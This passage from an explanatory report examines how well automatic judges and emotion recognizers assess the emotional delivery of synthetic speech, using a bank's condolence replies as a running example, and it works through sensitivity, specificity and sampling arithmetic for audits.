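A judging prompt may also conflict with the voice, because it usually names the emotion the clip should express. A model that tends to follow text might confirm "compassionate" whatever the voice sounds like. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the voice company Hume AI, reports results that fit this concern. It compared seven audio-language judges with human raters on how expressive synthetic speech was. The average correlation was 0.47 when the tests included cases with an explicit instruction or an emotion obvious from the text, and 0.25 without those cases.

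Ayllon and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation. Clips in the easy tests tended either to express the target emotion clearly or to miss it clearly, so people and models had little reason to disagree. A developer could test which explanation applies by resubmitting the same clips with the wrong target emotion. If the scores hardly fall, the model is mostly confirming whatever emotion the prompt names.

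### Comparing is easier than naming

Audio-language models do much better when they compare two recordings than when they label one. When Ayllon and colleagues asked models to name the emotion in a recording from a list of 48, the best model was right 22.7% of the time. Many of the options are close in meaning, so some of the wrong answers were probably close to the right one. But when the models heard two recordings and chose the one that expressed a given emotion more strongly, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 88.5% of 200 pairs.

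This is encouraging for a developer who wants to know which of two voices sounds calmer. However, the correct answers came from existing emotion scores for the recordings, and the test does not show how well the model would compare two nearly identical versions of one synthetic sentence. *What Comes Next?* (2026) found that three open audio-language judges gave different systems similar scores for speech, and suggests that the judges may have been unable to distinguish fine differences in emotion and prosody.

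A developer may also want to know whether the tone suits the words. Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Naturalness* with sentences synthesized in a deliberately wrong emotion, such as the news of a beloved dog's death in a euphoric voice. Three linguists and four audio-language models marked each clip as appropriate or not. The final set had 46 clips, half of them appropriate.

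Only Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the linguists more often than chance would explain. When it was asked about emotional appropriateness alone, its judgments correlated with theirs at 0.46 with a transcript and 0.30 without one. A transcript can help because the task is to compare the words with the tone. When asked only how natural the speech sounded, even Gemini 3.5 Flash did not reliably detect mismatches between the two. Developers who want to catch errors such as condolences delivered in a euphoric voice therefore have to ask about emotion explicitly.

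Some of the other models gave every clip the same mark, especially when the prompt asked for ten scores at once. The average score from such a judge looks perfectly stable but contains no information about the clips' quality. Submitting a few obviously bad clips is a quick way to check for this problem.

### Louder and more cheerful

*Louder, Longer, Livelier*, the September 2026 audit cited earlier for its result on happy speech, shows what can go wrong when the prompt asks for general quality. It covers two general Gemini models and four judges trained to assess speech. Five of the six can compare two clips.

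The emotional recordings came from ten speakers, who each read the same 20 sentences in a neutral, happy, sad and angry voice. The researchers equalized the loudness and asked the judges which of two recordings was better, counting a tie as half a win. They asked 15 listeners similar questions. To test the effect of loudness, they changed only the volume of synthetic clips, raising it by 6 decibels.

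| Comparison | Listeners chose the first | Judges chose the first (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or neutral | 41% | 53% |
| Sad or neutral | 22% | 40% |
| 6 decibels louder or original | 61% | 58% |

The judges favoured both happy and sad speech more than listeners did, and three of the five significantly preferred the happy version. Each judge compared all 200 pairs, but the listeners' figure for happy speech comes from only 15 and is not significantly different from an even split. The 12-point gap between listeners and judges is therefore a rough estimate.

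Listeners and judges both favoured the louder clips. Their agreement doesn't validate the judges here, because turning up the volume doesn't improve a synthesizer. Developers can remove the problem by setting all clips to the same loudness first.

The judges' written explanations were little help in finding these biases. Those from UniSRM, one of the specialized judges, never used words such as "loud" or "volume", even though the extra volume had changed its verdicts. The judges' explanations covered naturalness and prosody whatever the researchers had altered, and rarely named the emotion. In one case, a judge gave a neutral reading 9 out of 10 and the same speaker's sad reading 2, describing the sad one as "very flat and robotic". The judge had detected real features of the delivery but scored them as defects, so it might also mark down a slow, subdued condolence.

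The researchers asked both judges and listeners about naturalness or overall quality, not emotion, so the audit doesn't show that the judges would mistake a neutral voice for a happy one.

### Training a judge on graded comparisons

Developers can train a judge on the decisions they want it to reproduce, rather than prompt a general model. Tsai and colleagues trained such a judge, SES-Judge, in September 2026 using a collection of listener judgments called SES-Bench.

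Each item in SES-Bench has a human reference recording and two synthetic clips, A and B. Both clips come either from text-to-speech systems or from voice converters, which change the speaker of a recording. Five annotators chose one of seven answers, from B3 (B is clearly closer to the reference in emotion) through "same" to A3 (A is clearly closer). These answers show how large the difference is, while the same team's earlier test in *The False Resonance* recorded only which clip was closer. There are 2,974 comparisons for training and 848 for testing.

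SES-Judge starts from an existing regressor built on WavLM, a general speech encoder. Tsai and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a small set of layers that combine its internal features into a new embedding. The score is still the cosine similarity between two embeddings, but training now directly shapes the angles between them.

The training objective, called ordinal regression, turns the difference between two similarity scores into probabilities for the seven answers:

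P(answer k or lower) = σ(tₖ − a × (s(A) − s(B)))

The answers run from B3 (lowest) to A3 (highest). s(A) and s(B) are the two clips' similarities to the reference, σ is the S-shaped curve from the earlier reward example, a is a learned scale, and the learned thresholds t separate neighbouring answers. The thresholds are symmetric around zero, so swapping A and B reverses the probabilities.

Suppose the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and a is 5. If clip A has a similarity of 0.8 and clip B 0.5, the predicted answers are:

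| B3 | B2 | B1 | Same | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Training then minimizes the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the annotators' votes. If one annotator answers "same", two choose A1 and two choose A2, the error is 1.55. If the judge had swapped the two similarities, the error would be 2.84. A split vote is still useful because it teaches the judge that the two scores should be close.

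### How much the listeners' choices add

Tsai and colleagues tested SES-Judge on a different corpus and included two systems absent from its training data, the synthesizer Qwen3-TTS and the voice converter Seed-VC. Every test pair contained a clip from one of these two and a clip from a system in the training data. The rank correlation covers all 848 comparisons and accounts for how strongly listeners preferred one clip. Accuracy covers the 635 comparisons in which a majority of annotators chose A or B.

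| Judge | Rank correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SES-Judge | 0.53 | 75.0% |
| Same WavLM encoder, trained on podcast ratings | 0.48 | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.38 | 60.6% |
| emotion2vec similarity | 0.31 | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.07 | 3.2% |

SES-Judge was significantly better than every alternative on both measures, but training on listeners' comparisons accounts for only part of its lead over emotion2vec. A version with the same encoder and the same way of combining features, trained only to predict valence, arousal and dominance in podcast clips (second row), was 6 points more accurate than emotion2vec. Training on the comparisons added another 3 points. A developer without listener data could therefore get much of the benefit by choosing a better encoder and taking the embedding from a combination of its layers.

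Training on synthetic speech does not explain the rest of the improvement. Tsai and colleagues added the same synthetic clips to the training data of ordinary emotion classifiers, labelling each clip with the emotion of its reference, and the best accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.6%. Many of those labels were probably wrong, since a synthesizer given an angry reference doesn't always produce angry speech. Asking listeners about each pair avoids assuming that a clip has the same emotion as its reference.

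Accuracy makes the two audio-language models look worse than they are, because any answer of "same" counts as wrong. Qwen3-Omni answered "same" for 95% of these pairs. It chose a clip in only about 32 cases and was right in about 20. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a higher correlation than emotion2vec but lower accuracy, perhaps partly for the same reason. Tsai and colleagues averaged ten answers per comparison, five with the clips in each order, so a single query would probably be less reliable.

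SES-Judge has limits as a replacement for listeners. It needs a reference recording, so a funeral home would first have to record someone delivering the condolence well. Like other similarity scores, it may also penalize equally good readings that differ from the reference. The test references are acted recordings from CREMA-D, and Tsai and colleagues left out those labelled only as neutral, so the results provide little evidence of how well it judges calm, restrained delivery.

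Tsai and colleagues also didn't repeat the tests in which a matching voice or matching words misled emotion2vec, so SES-Judge may have some of the same bias. It's unclear how well the judge would compare two new systems, because every test pair included a familiar one. They leave its use as a reward model to future work, so its resistance to reward hacking is untested.

### Guiding a general model with a few hundred judgments

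Researchers can also use listener data to correct an audio-language model. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this for dubbing. The judge takes an English original and two Japanese versions, picks the better version overall, and compares the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults.

Native Japanese listeners rated two clips as equally good in 55% of their judgments on the five aspects, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eight models tested without training, did so in 20%. For a developer comparing two similar voices, a judge like this would report many differences that listeners don't hear.

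Huo and colleagues used 315 comparisons judged by listeners to test which automatic measurements predicted the listeners' verdicts. For emotion, they kept the mismatch in arousal between each version and the original. On its own, this measurement predicted verdicts weakly, with a macro-F1 of 36%, compared with 19% for a baseline based only on how common each verdict was. They converted each measurement into probabilities for "A", "tie" and "B", and gave these to Gemini along with the audio, as hints it could override.

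On new comparisons, the hints raised Gemini's average macro-F1 across the five aspects from 42% to 49%, but did not detectably change its accuracy in picking the overall winner. The gain for emotion alone may have been larger or smaller than the average. Still, the experiment suggests that it is sensible to use a recognizer's output as one piece of evidence, provided developers have measured its reliability against listeners' judgments.

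Huo and colleagues then used Gemini's verdicts to train a smaller judge. When all three listeners agreed on the overall winner, the judge picked the same one in 82% of comparisons. When they split two to one, it matched the majority in only 52%, about the same as guessing. The explanations could also mislead people. Listeners tended to prefer the longer, more detailed explanations from another version of the judge, mainly when at least one of its verdicts was wrong.

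## Can these scores find unsuitable delivery in sensitive conversations?

A recognizer can catch some unsuitable delivery, mainly speech that is too lively for the occasion. But it only estimates which emotion a voice conveys, and a clearly conveyed emotion can still be one the listener doesn't want to hear. Unsuitable replies are also rare in any service good enough to launch, so most of the replies it flags will be suitable.

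### Why "sad" is the wrong target

Suppose a caller tells a bank's automated voice, "My mother died last week, and I need to close her account." The voice answers, "I'm sorry for your loss. I can help you with that." The caller probably wants to hear someone calm and kind who can deal with the account. A cheerful reply sounds as if the bank hasn't taken in the news, and a flat one sounds indifferent. A theatrical reply, with a catch in the voice, sounds insincere and draws attention away from the caller's grief.

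If the bank scored four versions of the reply with a classifier and a regressor, it might get results like these invented ones:

| Delivery | Probability of "sad" | Arousal (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| Cheerful | 0.02 | 5.2 |
| Flat | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| Theatrical | 0.95 | 4.4 |

The theatrical reply gets the highest sadness score. The cheerful reply is easy to identify by its arousal score, and the theatrical one can be identified fairly well, but neither score separates the gentle reply from the flat one because recognizers identify quiet states poorly.

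Some recent scoring guides for conversational systems treat these failures separately. The guide in *EmoOmni* (2026) gives zero out of two points for a frivolous tone towards a sad user or an indifferent, mechanical reply to strong emotion, and one point for a polite but flat reply. One example in *UUBench* (2026) is a reply that acknowledges a mild feeling but slightly overstates it, a lesser form of the theatrical failure.

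Copying the user's emotion isn't a reliable rule either. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a voice assistant should sound for each of 12 user emotions. An excited user gets an "upbeat, bright, lively" reply, which matches the user's mood, but a sad user gets a "warm, gentle, reassuring" one and an angry user gets a "calm, firm, controlled" one.

The same voice can also suit one task and not another. In *EmojiVoice*, 24 people found a plain synthetic voice "tired and depressed" as a robot helper but neutral when it read a story. They rated the most expressive of three voices 5.25 out of 10 for suitability as a helper, compared with 6.96 for a voice that was simply pleasant. For storytelling, the expressive voice had the highest average. Wagner, Beskow and colleagues argue in *Speech Synthesis Evaluation* that no single standard of good speech applies in every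 situation. They imagine a skilled actor's reading of a poem, which would sound wrong as an answer to a telephone inquiry.

### Which voice would customers rather talk to?

Girard and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on customer service. They took 120 replies improvised by actors playing company representatives and used six commercial synthesizers to speak the same words. Listeners heard what the customer had just said, then two versions of the reply. Half the listeners were asked to choose the voice that sounded more like a real person, and the other half the one they would prefer to talk to.

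Listeners chose the synthesizer over the actor in 19% of human-likeness trials and 36% of preference trials. The most preferred system, from the company Cartesia, was chosen over the actor in 49% of its preference trials, so people were about as willing to talk to it as to the actors. The systems also ranked differently on the two questions. Rime had a 68% chance of beating an average system on human-likeness but a 49% chance on preference, while Google's chances were 33% and 49%.

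Girard and colleagues also tested three automatic naturalness scores, UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, all trained to predict listeners' ratings. None reliably predicted which voice people would rather talk to. Higher UTMOS and UTMOSv2 scores went with lower human-likeness, and all three scores were lower for the actors than for every synthesizer. These results show that a judge trained on one kind of listener rating can fail on a closely related question. The researchers didn't test emotion recognizers, so the study can't show whether those would have done better.

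A bank should be careful about applying the results to bereaved callers. The replies came from eight kinds of business, including restaurants and roadside assistance, and the listeners were overhearing somebody else's call. They tended to prefer faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses. This preference makes sense for a hotel booking, but a caller who has just mentioned a death may well want slower speech with more pauses.

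### Benchmarks of empathetic replies

Some benchmarks try to account for the user's situation by combining a recognizer's label with the text of the conversation. In *OSUM-EChat* (2025), emotion2vec labels the emotion in the reply's voice, and GPT-4o rates the reply using that label, the text of both turns and a description of the user's voice. *Empathy Omni* (2025) uses a similar procedure. GPT-4o never receives the reply's audio, so if emotion2vec labels both the gentle and the flat condolence "neutral", GPT-4o cannot tell them apart.

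Other benchmarks give the audio to an audio-language model. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) asked models and people to rate how supportive replies sounded. On a three-point scale, GPT-4o's audio model ranked pairs of replies consistently with people 88.7% of the time, about as often as two people did with each other (86.5%). The test was lenient, because rankings counted as consistent even when one rater scored two replies equally and the other scored them one point apart. On a five-point scale, agreement between model and human ratings fell to 43%. The researchers also tried using models to score the emotion in the replies, but stopped because most replies sounded neutral and the models mainly judged the text.

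*Sympatheia* gives another example of a model agreeing with listeners more closely on whole systems than on finer distinctions. Twenty people rated how well spoken replies suited a user's stated emotion, and Qwen3-Omni rated replies in the same setting. Their average scores for the seven systems have a rank correlation of 0.71. But among the 12 emotions, the Sympatheia system's replies to angry users received Qwen3-Omni's second-lowest average (3.59 out of 5) and the listeners' highest (4.71). The exact figures are uncertain because there were only about ten listener ratings per emotion.

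Judges trained for the purpose look more promising. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 4,000 spoken dialogues, with each reply graded from 1 to 4. A grade of 2 means the reply is correct but emotionally detached, and one of the ten tasks is softening bad news. The trained judge gave the right grade 83.8% of the time, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4o's audio model. However, a language model wrote the training replies and their grades, and most of the test material came from the same process. Each grade also covers both words and tone, so a bank couldn't tell from a low grade which of the two to fix.

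The reward model in *EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores a reply's words from 0 to 5 and, separately, its tone as right or wrong. Its inputs are the user's speech, the user's inferred emotional state and the spoken reply. To train it to judge tone, the researchers synthesized replies in mismatched emotional styles. These examples are probably closer to obvious mismatches, such as a condolence in a cheerful voice, than to subtle ones, such as a condolence that sounds slightly flat.

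*EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 conversational models on neutral sentences, each spoken in different vocal styles, so that only the user's voice showed how the reply should change. Even the best model struggled when the user's voice was highly expressive. A bank could build a similar test by recording "I need to close my mother's account" in a brisk voice and a tearful one, then asking listeners whether each reply suits the caller.

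### Writing down what the voice should sound like

"Be compassionate" is too vague for software to check. A developer can replace most of it with permitted ranges and forbidden states. For the bank's replies after a caller mentions a death, an invented version might be:

| Requirement | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal between 3.0 and 3.7 for this voice | Regressor | A flat reply within the range |
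| Probability of "happy" below 0.2 | Classifier | Brightness that the classifier labels neutral |
| No laughs or sobs | A separate sound detector | A tremble within the words |
| Between 3 and 4.5 syllables per second | Transcript aligned with the audio | Pauses in the wrong places |
| Kind and sincere | Listeners | Differences between callers |

Listeners' judgments should also determine the score ranges. The developer generates several hundred replies in the chosen voice, asks people which ones suit a bereaved caller, and sets a range that covers the scores of, say, 95% of the approved replies. Each voice needs its own range, because the same delivery can score differently in different voices.

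*VoxSafeBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for voice assistants, uses a simple rule of this kind to discard synthetic speech that was meant to sound highly activated but that the audEERING model rates below 0.7 for arousal (5.2 on the seven-point scale). It needs only a lower limit because the rule is meant to exclude weak delivery. For the bank, the upper limit matters more because the lower limit can't reliably distinguish flat delivery from gentle delivery.

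The table has no minimum for valence because valence ratings depend partly on the words. For fixed phrases, the developer could compare each new clip's valence with that of approved readings of the same phrase, so that the wording affects both equally.

The requirements also have to change during the call. Once the caller asks about a replacement card, a brighter tone may be welcome. A recognizer that receives only the reply has no information about the stage of the conversation, so another component has to choose the rules, probably from the transcript. If that component misses the mother's death, a cheerful condolence will pass as ordinary friendliness. One user of *EmojiVoice* heard a storytelling voice use a laughing tone to describe a princess falling deeper into addiction. A ban on laughter would have caught this only if the software had identified the topic as serious.

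### Why most flagged replies are fine

Suppose the bank checks 10,000 replies, and 2% are unsuitable. The judge flags 80% of the unsuitable replies (its *sensitivity*) and passes 90% of the suitable ones (its *specificity*). These invented rates are generous for a recognizer judging subtle delivery.

| | Unsuitable | Suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Passed | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
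| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged replies are unsuitable. The judge wrongly flags a small share of suitable replies, but there are 49 suitable replies for every unsuitable one.

The flags still help reviewers, who will find seven times as many failures per hour by listening to flagged replies as by listening to random ones. The bank could also generate a new version of each flagged reply and repeat until one passes. If the judge's errors were independent from one attempt to the next, this would cut the share of unsuitable replies from 2% to about 0.45%. But a synthesizer may produce the same fault each time, and the judge may miss it each time.

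A manager who took the flag rate as the failure rate would report 11.4%, almost six times the true figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the two:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

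true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, this is (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.014 ÷ 0.70, which recovers the 2%.

### When the synthesizer changes

The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the bank installs a new synthesizer whose replies are just as suitable, but the judge rejects more of them because of how they sound, so its specificity falls to 85%. The judge now flags 160 unsuitable replies and 1,470 suitable ones, or 16.3% of all replies. The old correction gives (0.163 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 9%. The bank would conclude that the failure rate had more than quadrupled, although it had not changed.

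The mistake can also go the other way:

| Synthesizer | True rate | Specificity | Flagged | Rate after the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 90% | 11.4% | 2.0% |
| Equally suitable, different sound | 2% | 85% | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| Worse, but easier for the judge to pass | 5% | 93% | 10.7% | 0.9% |

The last synthesizer appears to fail callers less than half as often as the original, but it actually fails them two and a half times as often. The correction would give the right answer in both cases if it used new estimates of specificity. For the second row, the result would be (0.163 − 0.15) ÷ 0.65, or 2%.

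Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same reversal in real data from language models answering biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. When Fiedler applied a shared correction to both, the more accurate model appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge, Mistral Large, was far better at spotting the less accurate model's mistakes.

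Dividing by the correction's denominator magnifies such errors, especially when the denominator is small. When it is 0.70, a 5-point drop in specificity shifts the estimate by 7 points. If sensitivity were 50% and specificity 60%, the denominator would be 0.10, and the same drop would shift the estimate by almost 50 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each system as a measure of the judge's quality.

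The bank should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity again for every new synthesizer. It should also do this for every new voice on the same synthesizer, since Girard and colleagues found that voices within a system differed about three quarters as much as the systems did.

### What people should listen to

If the bank listened only to flagged replies, it would miss the 40 failures that the judge passed. It also needs people to rate a random sample of all replies, or at least of those that passed.

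Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertainty about the judge carries over into the corrected rate. Leaving out small adjustments for sample size, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(F(1 − F) ÷ n + (1 − T)² × S₀(1 − S₀) ÷ m₀ + T² × S₁(1 − S₁) ÷ m₁) ÷ (S₀ + S₁ − 1)

F is the flag rate among n replies, T is the corrected rate, S₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ suitable replies, and S₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ unsuitable replies.

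If people have rated 200 suitable and 50 unsuitable replies to measure the judge's errors, the margin is about 6 points either way, which makes an estimate of 2% nearly worthless. With 2,000 suitable replies, it is still about 2 points. Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about specificity. The unsuitable replies hardly affect it because T² is only 0.0004.

For rare failures, it is more accurate to skip the correction and count what people find. If listeners rated 2,000 random replies and ignored the judge, the margin would be only about 0.6 points. The judge can improve on this by deciding where people listen. Suppose they rate all 1,140 flagged replies and a random 1,000 of the 8,860 that passed:

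- Among the flagged replies, they find all 160 failures, so this number has no sampling error.
- Among the 1,000 passed replies, they find 5 failures. Scaled up to 8,860, that makes about 44, with a 95% interval from roughly 14 to 103.

The total is about 204 failures, or 2.0%, with an interval from 1.7% to 2.6%. The same ratings give new estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity for this synthesizer. At 24 seconds per clip, one person could finish the ratings in about 14 hours, though playing the caller's words first would take longer.

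These calculations treat the listeners' verdicts as correct. If a single listener wrongly rejected 1% of suitable replies, that would add 98 false failures to the 200 real ones. Having three people judge each reply and taking the majority verdict would remove most of these errors, but it would not resolve differences of opinion about what sounds kind. The listeners should include people who have made this sort of call themselves, and the bank should report how often the listeners disagreed.

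A useful audit report would then give the synthesizer version, the voice, and the share of replies that listeners found unsuitable (2.0%, with an interval from 1.7% to 2.6%). It would also give the number of replies people rated, how those replies were chosen, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, each with an interval. If the next version scored 1.8% with a similar interval, the bank would have no good evidence that the new version was better.
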